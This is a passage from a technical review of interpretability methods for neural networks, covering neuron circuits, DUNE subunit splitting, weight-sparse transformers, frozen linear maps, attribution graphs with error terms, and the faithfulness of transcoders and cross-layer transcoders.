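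The readable diagram also shows only 23 of the 257 neurons that the method found for the question, or 9%. Arora and colleagues had already removed 12 others by hand because they were active on every task and at many positions, and so did not seem specific to this one. They acknowledge that reasonably comprehensive circuits still contain too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

How interpretable a neuron looks depends partly on how strongly it is active. Shabalin and Piotrowski used an automated test of how easily the examples that activate one unit can be distinguished from those that activate other units. Neurons did about as well as transcoder features when the examples came from the strongest activations, but noticeably worse when they came from the full range.

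Their study also contains some of the best evidence that neurons are more than a convenient choice of axes. They trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting points. At most of the sizes they tried, more than half of the features that both transcoders learned were close copies of single neurons. Many of the other features changed from one training run to the next. A transcoder can learn features in any direction, so the fact that different runs repeatedly found the neurons' directions suggests that those directions matter in the original layer.

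### Splitting a neuron without error

*DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) unfolds a mixed neuron into several subunits that always add up to the original. The method first collects the inputs that activate the neuron most. For each input, it calculates how much every neuron in the previous layer contributed, by multiplying that neuron's activation by the connecting weight. It then groups inputs with similar contributions, on the assumption that different concepts reach the neuron through different connections. Each group gets a subunit. If a connection matters clearly more to one group, that group's subunit receives the whole weight. Otherwise the subunits share it.

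Suppose a unit computes 2 × dog + 2 × violin + brightness, where each word stands for the activation of an earlier unit. The method might split this into

subunit A = 2 × dog + ½ × brightness

subunit B = 2 × violin + ½ × brightness

For a bright picture of a dog, with the values 1, 0 and 1, A is 2.5 and B is 0.5, which add up to the original 3. The split is exact for all inputs because the two sets of weights add up to the original weights. The unit applies any nonlinear function after the addition.

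The main test used DINOv2, an image model. Bağcı and colleagues scored how similar the images that most activate each unit are to one another, and measured how well a classifier worked with each method's reconstruction of the model's activations:

| Units | Coherence score | Classification accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original units | 36.2 | 84.3% |
| DUNE subunits | 64.9 | 84.3% |
| Most coherent sparse autoencoder | 56.9 | 82.9% |
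| Most accurate sparse autoencoder | 22.6 | 84.3% |

When AI models judged the coherence of the images instead, DUNE came second of twelve, behind a method that lost six points of accuracy. The subunits also allowed more precise changes to an image-captioning model. To remove a cake from a caption, the researchers asked the model whether the image contained a cake, found the subunits that contributed most to "Yes", and suppressed them. The captions then kept more of the other objects than after similar changes to the original units or to the features of four sparse autoencoders.

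Exactness did not produce these results, because splitting the example unit into (dog + violin + brightness) and (dog + violin) is equally exact but does not isolate dog, violin or brightness.

DUNE's split explains only why a unit became active. Later layers of the original model receive the total, 3, and a bright picture of a violin produces the same total. If the model treats the two pictures differently, it must use other units to tell them apart. DUNE also splits each unit separately, so one concept can end up in subunits of many different units. The low score of the original units may be weak evidence about neurons in the sense that Arora and colleagues use. There are 768 of these units, each computed from 3,072 values, so they appear to be coordinates of an MLP layer's output rather than activations inside the layer.

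### Training with mostly zero weights

The other idea was to train networks that are easier to understand. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code. After every training step, they kept only the largest entries of each weight matrix and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Each neuron could then read from and write to only a few coordinates of the residual stream, which discouraged the model from spreading a concept over many coordinates. The constraint also gives the residual stream special axes, because rotating a matrix of mostly zeros would generally make many of those zeros nonzero.

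They wrote 20 simple tasks that make the model choose between two possible next tokens, such as a single or a double quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that still performed well when every other part of the model was fixed at its average value. A training procedure learned which parts to keep by penalising both mistakes and circuit size. The resulting circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as circuits from ordinary models that predict code equally well.

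The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects opening quotation marks, and another has a positive activation for double marks and a negative one for single marks. An attention head then uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and the second neuron's signal to copy its type to the end of the string.

A second circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. An attention head averages a signal for opening brackets over the preceding text, and a high average indicates a list inside another list. Gao and colleagues used this mechanism to predict two kinds of error on inputs unlike those used to find the circuit. An unmatched opening bracket in an earlier comment should raise the average and make the model close a simple list with two brackets. In a very long nested list, the average should fall so low that the model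 closes it with only one. Both errors occurred, and the second is explicitly reported for the full model, with nothing removed.

Even in these models, some neurons and channels have several meanings, especially on harder tasks. The models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of similar ability, so Gao and colleagues do not expect the approach to produce competitive large models. They also trained some sparse models alongside an ordinary one, with learned translations between their activations. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to output the other mark. They describe this work as preliminary.

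### Readable circuits that the model does not use

Gao and colleagues warn that replacing parts with their averages is an imperfect test of whether a circuit reflects what the model does. A later replication supports this warning. The researcher trained sparse models on simple stories and confirmed that they usually have smaller circuits than ordinary models, and that the circuits look readable. But the search could also find circuits for things the model does not do.

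One test used sentences such as "when Rita went home," where the correct next word is "she" after a female name and "he" after a male one. The researcher then replaced these targets with nonsensical ones, "when" for female names and "is" for male names. The search still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that gave these answers more than 95% of the time. The real task needed about 10 nodes, so the nonsensical one was only a little harder to fit.

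Circuits for real tasks could also work differently from the model. One attention head attended strongly to the name in the full model, but equally to every word in a circuit for the pronoun task. That circuit gave the right answer only because the remaining signals were close to zero everywhere except at the name. In other circuits, a node's role changed after the search had removed its neighbours.

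The clearest failure appeared when the researcher changed the inputs. The task was to complete sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged" with "him" or "her", matching the first name. In all the sentences used for the search, the two names had different genders, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the opposite of the second name's gender. Of 100 searches, 77 produced a circuit that did well on these sentences. When both names had the same gender, many of those circuits gave almost no probability to the right answer, whereas the full model gave it 81% on average. These circuits were small and readable, but they followed a different rule from the model's.

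These results are evidence against the search method, but not against training with sparse weights. The replication also mostly set removed parts to zero instead of to their averages, which gave smaller circuits and may have made them less faithful. The bracket circuit has better support because it correctly predicted errors in the full model. Arora and colleagues chose neurons by their estimated effects instead of searching for the best-scoring set, so their method was less likely to produce a mechanism that the model doesn't use. But their 40 test pairs came from the same templates as the training pairs, so a circuit could succeed on them and still fail on other kinds of sentences.

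## A linear map that is exact for one prompt

If we fix a transformer's attention weights and normalisation divisors at the values they had on one prompt, part of its computation becomes linear. If we fix every other nonlinear factor in the same way, the whole model becomes a linear map, which multiplies its input by fixed numbers and adds the results. This map gives the model's exact output on that prompt but can be badly wrong about other inputs, even very similar ones.

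### Which factors to freeze

*Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* builds these maps by writing each of a model's operations as A(x) · x, where x is the operation's input and the matrix A(x) also depends on x. The method fixes A at its value for the prompt and lets only the other x vary. In Llama 3, this means the following:

- The normalisation divisors stay fixed.
- The attention weights stay fixed, and the value vectors can vary.
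- In a gated MLP neuron, whose activation is Swish(a) × b for two weighted sums a and b, Swish(a) stays fixed and b can vary. Swish(a) is a × sigmoid(a), and the sigmoid turns any number into one between 0 and 1.

Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, the first version of the same paper, gives the rule for MLP neurons, but a different rule would be equally exact. Suppose Swish(a) is 3 and b is 4, so the neuron's activation is 12. We could instead fix b and sigmoid(a) and let the remaining factor, a, vary. Both rules give 12 on the prompt. If b then rises by 10%, the first rule predicts 13.2 and the second predicts no change. If a rises by 10%, the predictions are the other way round. (The scoring rule that Arora and colleagues used for neurons splits the credit equally.)

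Gated activations are convenient because they contain an explicit factor that can be left to vary. They aren't strictly necessary for exactness, since one can write any function's output as (output ÷ input) × input, provided the input isn't zero. Biases are a problem because they add a constant. A matrix multiplied by zero always gives zero, so a model with biases would need an extra term in the sum. Many open models have no biases in their linear layers, and for them the final vector, which the model then converts into logits, is

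output = J₁x₁ + J₂x₂ + … + Jₖxₖ

where x₁ to xₖ are the embeddings of the prompt's tokens. Each J is a matrix, with 3,072 rows and columns in Llama 3.2 3B. Although J₁ multiplies only the first token's embedding, its entries depend on the whole prompt, so J₁x₁ is not what the first token would contribute in another sentence.

With numbers stored to about 16 digits, the relative error of this sum is below 10⁻¹³. Computing all the matrices takes about 10 seconds for an eight-token prompt in Llama 3.2 3B.

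### One function, frozen at one point

The Swish function, f(x) = x × sigmoid(x), shows what freezing gets right and wrong. At x = 2 the sigmoid is 0.881, so the frozen map is 0.881x. The table compares this map with the tangent at x = 2, the line that has the same value and slope as f there.

| x | True value | Frozen map | Tangent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.762 | 1.762 | 1.762 |
| 2.1 | 1.871 | 1.850 | 1.871 |
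| 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.420 |
| −2 | −0.238 | −1.762 | −2.602 |

At x = −2 the frozen map is far off because the sigmoid there is 0.119 instead of 0.881. The map is also inaccurate for small changes around x = 2. Its slope is 0.881, but the function's slope at 2 is 1.091 because raising x also raises the sigmoid, which the map holds fixed. When x goes from 2 to 2.1, the function rises by 0.109, while the frozen map rises by 0.088, about a fifth too little.

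The frozen map can even get the direction of a change wrong. If we freeze the sigmoid at x = −2 instead, the map is 0.119x, which predicts that a small increase in x raises the output. But the output falls, because the true slope there is −0.091.

The ordinary slope, by contrast, predicts small changes correctly, but multiplying it by the input gives 1.091 × 2 = 2.182 instead of 1.762. The tangent line reproduces the output only by adding a constant, here −0.420. Golden found that in language models, too, multiplying the ordinary Jacobian (the matrix of true sensitivities) by the input does not reproduce the output.

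The phrase "locally linear" in the first version's title is therefore misleading, and the later version calls the maps "pointwise" linear. A plain ReLU network is linear over regions, because one matrix describes it for all nearby inputs that keep the same neurons on. A transformer has no such regions, and according to *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, its frozen matrices become extremely different a short distance away. The paper suggests that this matters less for language models, because their inputs are always tokens and nobody needs to know what happens between token embeddings. But replacing one word with another also moves the input to a new point, where the old map no longer applies. Ablation and patching move the activations in a similar way.

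### Reading words from the matrices

Golden splits the matrices with the singular value decomposition, as Ahmad, Joshi and Modi did with the matrices of attention heads. Golden then looks up the tokens closest to each piece's input and output directions. Given "The bridge out of Marin is the", Llama 3.2 3B predicts "most". The output directions of the largest pieces are closest to tokens such as "most" and "first". Their input directions are closest to "bridge", "Marin" and "is", and to some words with no clear connection to the prompt.

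The largest piece usually dominates. The stable rank measures this by dividing the sum of the squared sizes of all the pieces by the square of the largest size. It is 1 for a matrix with a single piece. Across 100 short phrases, the stable rank of the first token's matrix averaged 1.06 in Llama 3.2 3B and 1.01 in Qwen 3 4B. The paper concludes that language models work in "extremely low-dimensional subspaces".

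That conclusion needs more support, because reproducing a single output never requires more than one piece. For a prompt of one token with embedding x and output y, the matrix yxᵀ/|x|² turns x into y exactly, whatever the model does. It has a stable rank of 1, its input direction is x, and its output direction is y. Looking up the tokens nearest to these directions would again return the word in the prompt and the predicted word. Golden's matrices do come from the model's weights, and their smaller pieces contain information that this matrix could not. For "The broken", the second piece in Qwen 3 includes the Chinese words for bicycle, vase, necklace and window.

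Golden also tests the matrices on new prompts by computing one at an intermediate layer for "The Golden Gate", multiplying the embeddings of another prompt by it, and mixing the result into that layer's activations. Qwen 3 8B then continued "Here is a painting of the" with "Golden Gate Bridge in San Francisco". Golden takes this as validation that the matrices capture real meanings. These pilot tests, with one example for each of three models, show that a matrix can push a model towards a phrase. A harder test would be to predict how the output changes when someone alters the original prompt or the model's activations.

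### Adding trained features and an error term

Golden's maps connect the tokens directly to the output, so they skip the steps in between. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic used similar freezing to study those steps. They trained a cross-layer transcoder, a substitute for all of a model's MLP layers. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. The largest version for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token, and the largest for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million, with an average of 235 active.

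The substitute is only a rough copy. When it replaced all the MLP layers of the 18-layer model, the most likely next token stayed the same on 50% of test prompts, which were harder than average because they excluded tokens that the model predicted with high confidence. *DifFRACT* (2026) made a similar replacement in the image generator FLUX.1, using a separate transcoder for each of 32 layers. The new images kept the overall composition and style but differed in textures, small objects and sharp edges.

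Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a "local replacement model" for each prompt they study. They fix the attention weights and normalisation divisors at their values on that prompt, then add an error term to every MLP output at every token position. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), which uses the same kind of model, defines the term as

error = MLP output − transcoder's reconstruction

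Adding the error to the reconstruction gives back the MLP output, whatever the reconstruction was. Suppose an MLP layer outputs 10. If the transcoder gives 8, the error is 2, and if it gives −50, the error is 60, so the sum is 10 in both cases. The next layer then receives the same residual stream as in the original run, and so does every later layer, so the logits are also the same. A transcoder with random features, or with none, would therefore reproduce the logits as exactly as a good one.

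The error is a fixed number, so the output is guaranteed to be exact only for the original input. Suppose the input changes and the MLP layer would now output 6, while the good transcoder gives 7. The local replacement model still adds the old error of 2 and gets 9, which is further from 6 than the transcoder's output alone.

### What an attribution graph contains

An attribution graph is a diagram of the local replacement model on one prompt. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the likely next tokens. Each connection has a weight:

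contribution of A to B = activation of A × weight from A to B

With attention and normalisation frozen, these contributions add up exactly to feature B's total input. Each feature is active only if its input exceeds a threshold, so unlike Golden's maps, the model is not linear throughout. Changing one feature can therefore switch others on or off.

Complete graphs can have millions of connections even for short prompts, so Ameisen and colleagues remove the nodes and connections with little influence on the output. They then manually group features with similar roles. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku and reported that it gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

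One reason it fails is that the graphs take the attention weights as given. For example, the model continues "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph connects the earlier "Sally" to the prediction but doesn't show why the model attended to that word, even though selecting which word to attend to is the main function of an induction head. On a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, the graph traces the answer "B" to the letter B beside the correct option but doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. Both graphs describe models that match the original exactly on their prompt.

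### The share carried by errors

An error term has no incoming connections, so nobody can trace it further back, and it has no interpretation. The graph therefore explains less as more of the computation passes through error terms. The largest transcoders had an average reconstruction error of about 11.5% for the 18-layer model and 21.7% for Haiku.

These errors compound along a path. If every node gets 80% of its input from features or tokens and the rest from errors, only 64% of the influence remains after two steps. Ameisen and colleagues measure the errors' effect with two scores, both based on the absolute sizes of the contributions. The completeness score is the share of the important nodes' inputs that comes from features or tokens instead of errors. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that traces back to the prompt's tokens.

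For the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the 18-layer model continues with "telephone", the scores were as follows:

| Substitute for the MLP layers | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer transcoder | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Separate transcoder for each layer | 0.78 | 0.37 |

So even in the better graph, 39% of the influence on the output starts at an error term. Newer transcoders can do better on smaller models. *CLT-Forge* (2026) reports a completeness of about 0.95 and a replacement score of about 0.8 for GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B. Pruning lowers the scores because the removed nodes count as errors. In one graph, pruning from 236 nodes to 55 reduced completeness from 0.87 to 0.70.

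Error terms can also dominate a graph. When Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku for malware in a prompt with scrambled letters, it refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers couldn't tell what had triggered the refusal. The transcoder had probably seen little such text in training.

Circuits built from sparse autoencoder features have the same problem. Shi and colleagues discuss work by Marks and colleagues, who added the autoencoders' errors to their circuits as nodes. Removing the error nodes in the residual stream severely disrupted the model. The smaller circuits that Marks and colleagues interpreted had a faithfulness score of only 0.21.

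### Testing a graph on the original model

The exact match is no evidence that a graph describes the original model correctly, so Ameisen and colleagues treat each graph as a hypothesis. They test it by changing features' contributions inside the original model. In Haiku, the results of two such tests fit the graph for a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. Suppressing the "Dallas" features also weakened the "Texas" features but barely changed the "say a capital" features. Replacing the "Texas" features with "California" ones made the model answer "Sacramento".

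An addition problem gave a more mixed result. For 36 + 59, the graph showed one path for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the sum. When the researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 and 9 to get the last digit but kept the tens digit. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should give 92, since 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91.

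In a broader test on 20 prompts, they ablated every feature in the graph and measured the effect on later features. These effects had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence calculated from the graph. A feature's total influence through all paths was also a better predictor of how ablating it affected the output than its direct connection to the output was.

In a third test, which compared the models as a whole, Ameisen and colleagues made the same change to the local replacement model and the original, then measured how the activations changed in each. One layer later, the cosine similarity between the resulting changes in activations was about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. The differences grew over further layers, more in size than in direction. They suspect this happens because the replacement model keeps its normalisation divisors fixed, while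 the original recalculates them after every change.

Some apparent successes are nearly automatic. If a graph has a direct connection from A to B, suppressing A will almost always weaken B, because the connection was calculated from the same weights that carry the change. The test becomes informative at the next step, when the graph also predicts the effects on C and the final answer, so Lindsey and colleagues give the most weight to effects on the model's output. The tests also keep the attention weights fixed, so they can't reveal effects that pass through a change in attention.

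### Influence without the function

Bushnaq and colleagues raise a more basic objection, which they apply to their own attribution graphs between pieces of weight matrices. They distinguish attribution graphs from computational graphs, which specify the function that computes each node from the nodes before it and so can be run on new inputs. An attribution graph records only how strongly one node influenced another on a particular prompt, so computing the output still requires the original model.

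For example, suppose that a connection carries a contribution of 1.762 when the earlier node's value is 2. Each of these functions would give that contribution if we froze everything except one factor of x:

| Function | Value at x = 2 | Value at x = −2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.881 × x | 1.762 | −1.762 |
| sigmoid(x) × x | 1.762 | −0.238 |
| (0.4404 × x) × x | 1.762 | 1.762 |

The recorded number is the same in all three cases, and it doesn't tell us what would happen if x were −2.

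Bushnaq and colleagues calculate influence from gradients, but the result can also be too large or too small. They give the example of an attention head whose attention weights are close to 0 or 1. Suppose a head scores one token at 10 and another at 0, and a single earlier component supplies all of the 10. The first token gets a weight of 0.99995. Small changes to the score hardly affect this weight, so multiplying the gradient by 10 gives an influence of only about 0.0005. But removing the component makes the two scores equal, and the weight falls to 0.5.

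This objection applies somewhat differently to Anthropic's graphs. The local replacement model can be run as a network, and it specifies how each feature responds to its inputs. But the functions it uses may not match the original model's own steps. Its frozen attention weights and error terms also come from a single prompt.

Ameisen and colleagues tried to describe connections across prompts, not just on one, by studying the part of each connection that runs directly through the residual stream. The weight of this part is the same on every prompt. Many of the largest weights link features that are never active together, so they have no effect in practice. The connections were much easier to interpret when restricted to features active on two-digit addition. For instance, features for "6 + 9" and "7 + 8" both fed into features for answers ending in 5.

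Bushnaq and colleagues use attribution graphs despite these limitations because the graphs give a basic picture of how information flows through a model, as they have for cross-layer transcoders. They call the resulting explanations incomplete. To replace the attribution graphs with computational graphs, they plan to study how their weight components interact at each nonlinear function. A preliminary analysis suggests that these interactions are simpler than they could have been, though they call the evidence far from definitive.

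## Replacements that match every output by a different method

In a local replacement model, error terms compensate for the transcoder's mistakes on one prompt. More training could reduce these mistakes, but even a transcoder that reproduced a layer's output on every input in its training data, with no error terms, could compute that output differently from the layer. This is hard to check in a language model because nobody knows the model's true method. Researchers have therefore trained transcoders on small networks whose method they chose themselves.

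### Describing contents and modelling computation

Researchers studying circuits have moved from sparse autoencoders, which decompose activations into features, to transcoders, which imitate MLP layers. In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) admits to having underestimated how large a change this was. An autoencoder's features describe what an activation contains. They may be awkward for studying the next step of the computation, and their labels can be wrong, but they imply nothing about how the network produced the activation. A transcoder's features replace the neurons that computed the layer's output, so they do imply something about how the network computed it. Many different sets of features can turn the same inputs into the same outputs, just as many sorting algorithms put a list in the same order.

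Ameisen and colleagues measure a replacement's mechanistic faithfulness by how closely its responses to perturbations match the original model's. They note that a replacement with zero error on the training data could still be unfaithful, and that it might then make large errors on unfamiliar inputs.

A transcoder for a single layer has limited room to diverge from the original computation, because it has only one nonlinear step and is trained on the model's real activations, not the output of earlier transcoders. *Sparsely connected cross layer transcoders* relies on this limit to keep its replacement close to the original. Olah compares the constraint to forcing two sorting algorithms to have the same memory contents after every step, which would probably make them the same algorithm. But Olah also shows that a transcoder can diverge from the original computation even within one layer.

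### A transcoder that memorises

Olah's network computes the absolute value of each input coordinate with two neurons:

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

If x is −0.4, the first term is 0 and the second is 0.4. In the training data, each coordinate is either zero or a random number between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on this data with a penalty for active features recovered the original neurons almost exactly.

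Olah then made one input, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), appear again and again. When p made up 5% of the data, the transcoder learned a new feature that adds

p × ReLU(λ(x₁ + x₂ + x₃) − b)

to the output, where λ and b are learned numbers. This feature recognises p and produces the right answer for it. The features for the first three coordinates also changed, so that they no longer activate on p. The original network has no special treatment of p, so the transcoder had memorised something that the network had not.

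A simplified version with round numbers shows the consequences. Suppose no coordinate is negative, so the correct output equals the input, and consider only the first three. Let λ = 1 and b = 2, and let the feature for the first coordinate be ReLU(x₁ − x₂ − x₃), with similar features for the other two.

| Input | Original network | Transcoder |
|---|---|---|
| (0.7, 0, 0) | (0.7, 0, 0) | (0.7, 0, 0) |
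| (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) |
| (0.9, 1, 1) | (0.9, 1, 1) | (0.9, 0.9, 0.9) |
| (1, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |
| (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | (0, 0, 0) |

If the training data contained only p and inputs with a single nonzero coordinate, this transcoder would have no error at all.

According to Olah, when the original network has not memorised the input, such a feature forms only if the input recurs in the transcoder's training data and the training penalises active features. The original method needs three active features on p, while the memorising feature needs only itself, so it lowers the penalty every time p appears. When Olah varied the amount of repetition and the strength of the penalty, their product determined whether the feature formed.

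A transcoder's memorising features can be correct, because language models probably memorise some texts and a faithful transcoder should have features for them. One has to examine the original model to tell whether it memorises a text or only the transcoder does.

### Comparing local slopes

In the table, lowering the first coordinate of p from 1 to 0.9 changes one output of the original network but all three outputs of the transcoder. The Jacobian records these local slopes, with one row per output and one column per input. At p, the two Jacobians are

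original: (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1)

transcoder: (1, 1, 1), (1, 1, 1), (1, 1, 1)

The outputs agree at this point, but the slopes reveal that the transcoder lets each coordinate influence the others.

Olah argues that the Jacobian is a natural way to compare mechanisms. Weights are hard to compare directly, because one can reorder a layer's neurons, or double a ReLU neuron's input weights and halve its output weights, without changing what the layer computes. None of this changes the Jacobian. Olah therefore added a penalty to the transcoder's training:

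penalty = sum of the squared differences between the two Jacobians' entries

Calculating whole Jacobians would take a huge amount of compute for a real model. Multiplying both Jacobians by the same random vector and comparing the results takes less, and gives the same penalty on average, up to a constant factor. In the toy model, this removed the memorising feature, although the features for the three coordinates remained slightly distorted.

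Olah calls the work very preliminary. First, a transcoder can match the slopes spuriously by learning features with large weights and very negative biases, which are barely active but have steep slopes. A similar problem, called gradient masking, occurs when image classifiers are trained to resist adversarial attacks. Second, a perfect match may be undesirable if the model uses superposition. If one feature is spread over ten neurons, activating it also turns on part of the response to everything else those neurons represent. The Jacobian then has one large piece for the feature and nine small ones that a good explanation should leave out. Slopes also describe only tiny changes, so two layers with equal slopes at every training input could still respond differently to an ablation.

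### Transcoders for real MLP layers

In language models, researchers usually compare Jacobians by their cosine similarity. In *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, Lindsey, Chen and colleagues found that this similarity between transcoders and the MLP layers of an 18-layer model seemed to fall as the transcoders grew. Part of the mismatch is built in, because each active feature responds to one direction and writes along one direction. A transcoder with 50 active features can therefore respond to small changes in at most 50 independent directions, while an MLP layer can respond to many more. The paper reports a closer match when the features are replaced with a few active linear transformations, each of which can handle many directions at once.

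Shabalin and Piotrowski examined which features make a transcoder's Jacobian resemble that of the layer it replaces. For one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the similarity was only about 0.3. The features that closely copy single neurons reached the same similarity on their own, while the remaining features reached about 0.05. Superposition may account for some of the low overall score, if Olah is right about its effect on Jacobians. But in late layers, keeping only the layer's most active neurons, with no training, matched the Jacobian at least as well as the transcoder did.

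Many of the other features stayed partly aligned with their random starting directions. In one type of transcoder, the median cosine similarity between these features' input directions before and after training was 0.48, compared with about 0 for the features that copy neurons. This suggests that the training data leave many features partly undetermined.

Shabalin and Piotrowski also removed features for addition from a layer of Llama 3.1 8B. Removing the 28 neurons that earlier work had linked to addition lowered accuracy from 94.3% to 23.6%, and removing the contributions of 87 related transcoder features lowered it to 30.6%. Removing only those features that closely matched neurons lowered it to 75.2%. Removing only the others had no noticeable effect, so Shabalin and Piotrowski regard them as artefacts of training. The figures don't fully support this, because removing both groups lowered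 accuracy far more than removing the first alone. The second group may matter in combination with the first, like the backup heads in GPT-2.

A transcoder can also describe a model accurately but at unnecessary length. The "6 + 9" features in Anthropic's transcoders may be an example. Lindsey, Chen and colleagues cite other work suggesting that models arrange numbers geometrically and add them by simple transformations. If so, a table of separate sums is correct but misses this structure. Olah distinguishes this lack of simplicity, which makes an explanation harder to understand, from unfaithfulness, which can lead researchers to believe false things about the model.

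### Two steps turned into one

The cross-layer transcoders behind Anthropic's attribution graphs can diverge further from the network's own method, because their features can also write to later layers. This ability is useful when several layers repeat or amplify the same signal. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues found a chain of seven "Copenhagen" features when they used a separate transcoder for each layer. The cross-layer transcoder reduced this chain to features in layer 1. For this analogy, the average path from input to output had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with separate transcoders.

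The shorter graph can also leave out real steps. In the Copenhagen example, the separate transcoders showed "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" features reinforcing each other from layer to layer, and the cross-layer graph did not. Ameisen and colleagues say that if the model works this way, the cross-layer transcoder is unfaithful.

To test for skipped steps where the answer is known, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, built a two-layer network by hand. It computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where XOR means that exactly one of the two is true. Each input is 1 for true or −1 for false. The first layer has four neurons:

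e = ReLU(a − b − 1)

f = ReLU(b − a − 1)

g = ReLU(c − d − 1)

h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

If a is true and b is false, e is ReLU(1 + 1 − 1) = 1. For the other three combinations of a and b, it is 0. So e or f is 1 when a and b differ, and g or h is 1 when c and d differ. The second layer has one neuron:

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

It gives 1 when both pairs differ and 0 otherwise. Each of the nine values has its own direction in the residual stream, so the layers can pass information to each other without interference.

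Lange and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder, with 32 features per layer, on all 16 possible inputs. With a strong enough sparsity penalty, it reproduced the outputs of both layers perfectly using eight first-layer features and no second-layer features. The eight features work together as a lookup table. Four correspond to the four inputs for which the whole expression is true, and they write the intermediate values and the final answer together. The other four each detect that one of the XORs is false and cancel the contributions that would then be wrong.

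Transcoders trained separately for each layer also reproduced every output, but they kept the second step. Their second-layer features took e, f, g and h as inputs and were active only when the whole expression was true.

Interventions show that the original network needs this step. If a and c are true and b and d are false, then e and g are 1 and i is 1. Holding e at 0 before it reaches the second layer makes i equal to ReLU(1 − 1) = 0, which changes the answer from true to false. The cross-layer transcoder's circuit predicts no change, because it computes the answer directly from a, b, c and d. Cutting the connection between the layers makes i equal to ReLU(−1) = 0 on every input, so the network never outputs "true".

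### Why the penalty rewards the shortcut

Training rewards a cross-layer transcoder for accurate outputs and few active features, and neither requires it to keep the original network's intermediate steps. Some first-layer features have to be active anyway to reproduce the first layer's output. Using those same features to produce the second layer's output as well increases the training loss less than activating another feature would.

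Transcoders that keep a fixed number of features active don't penalize a feature for writing to more layers. Anthropic's version does, but only weakly. Its penalty depends on the feature's activation multiplied by the length of the vector formed by concatenating all its output vectors. If a feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of nine layers, the concatenated vector has length √9 = 3, whereas nine separate features, each writing to one layer, would have a total length of 9. The penalty also levels off for large values, which further favors the single feature.

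A shallow network often needs many more neurons than a deep one to compute the same thing, which should push the transcoder towards the original steps. Lange and colleagues accept this in principle but think the reduced penalty on extra output vectors often outweighs it. They also concede that a lookup table may be feasible only because their network has so few inputs.

They proposed measuring the length of each output vector separately and adding the lengths up, so that writing to nine layers would count as 9, but they had not tried it. A reader who tried this change on Qwen 3 models reported little difference in how active features were distributed over the layers. Another proposal is to let each feature write only to the next few layers, which would prevent the longest jumps but still allow short ones.

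### Evidence from GPT-2 and Gemma 2

Lange and colleagues looked for signs of skipped steps in real models. In GPT-2 small, their cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones. Separate transcoders, trained jointly on the same data, had similar numbers of active features in every layer. In Gemma 2 2B, they traced the most likely next token back through attribution graphs for several dozen prompts. In the cross-layer graphs, nearly all the contribution to that token came from features in the first two layers. In the graphs from separate transcoders, the contribution built up steadily over all layers.

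The two tools can also suggest different explanations of the same behaviour. Gemma 2 2B has memorised the MIT software licence, and continues "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or" with "sell". The separate transcoders showed one group of features for forms of "sell" and another for present-tense verbs in lists. The second group was active on 11 of 20 new prompts with such lists and on none of 20 other prompts. Suppressing two of its features changed the prediction to "selling", and had a similar effect on a made-up licence. The cross-layer graph contained no similar group and suggested that the model simply looks up the text.

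This is good evidence that the verb features affect the form of the word in general, but weaker evidence that the model uses them to recite the licence. Pushing along a direction can change an answer even if the model computed that answer another way. Lange and colleagues acknowledge that the cross-layer graph may be right, and that the separate transcoders may show intermediate steps that the model does not take.

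In two other cross-layer transcoders, Shabalin and Piotrowski found that the more a feature writes to later layers, the less its input direction resembles that of any neuron, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93. They take this as preliminary evidence that the connections across layers are unfaithful. But a feature that correctly merges work done by several layers might not resemble any single neuron either.

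A stronger comparison uses a task that researchers had already studied neuron by neuron. Given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", GPT-2 small predicts a later year, partly through neurons that lower the logits of years before the starting year and raise those of years after it. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* trained a cross-layer transcoder on this model. The feature with the most influence on "18" responds to late years in texts full of dates, so it is clearly relevant. But it promoted roughly the same large numbers when Goodfire varied the starting year. It would promote 62 even after a starting year of 90, when the neurons would lower the logit of 62. Another feature contributed only for starting years from 6 to 14. Goodfire selected the features using only the starting year 1711, so other features may supply the missing comparisons, but the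 ones it found divide up the task differently from the neurons.

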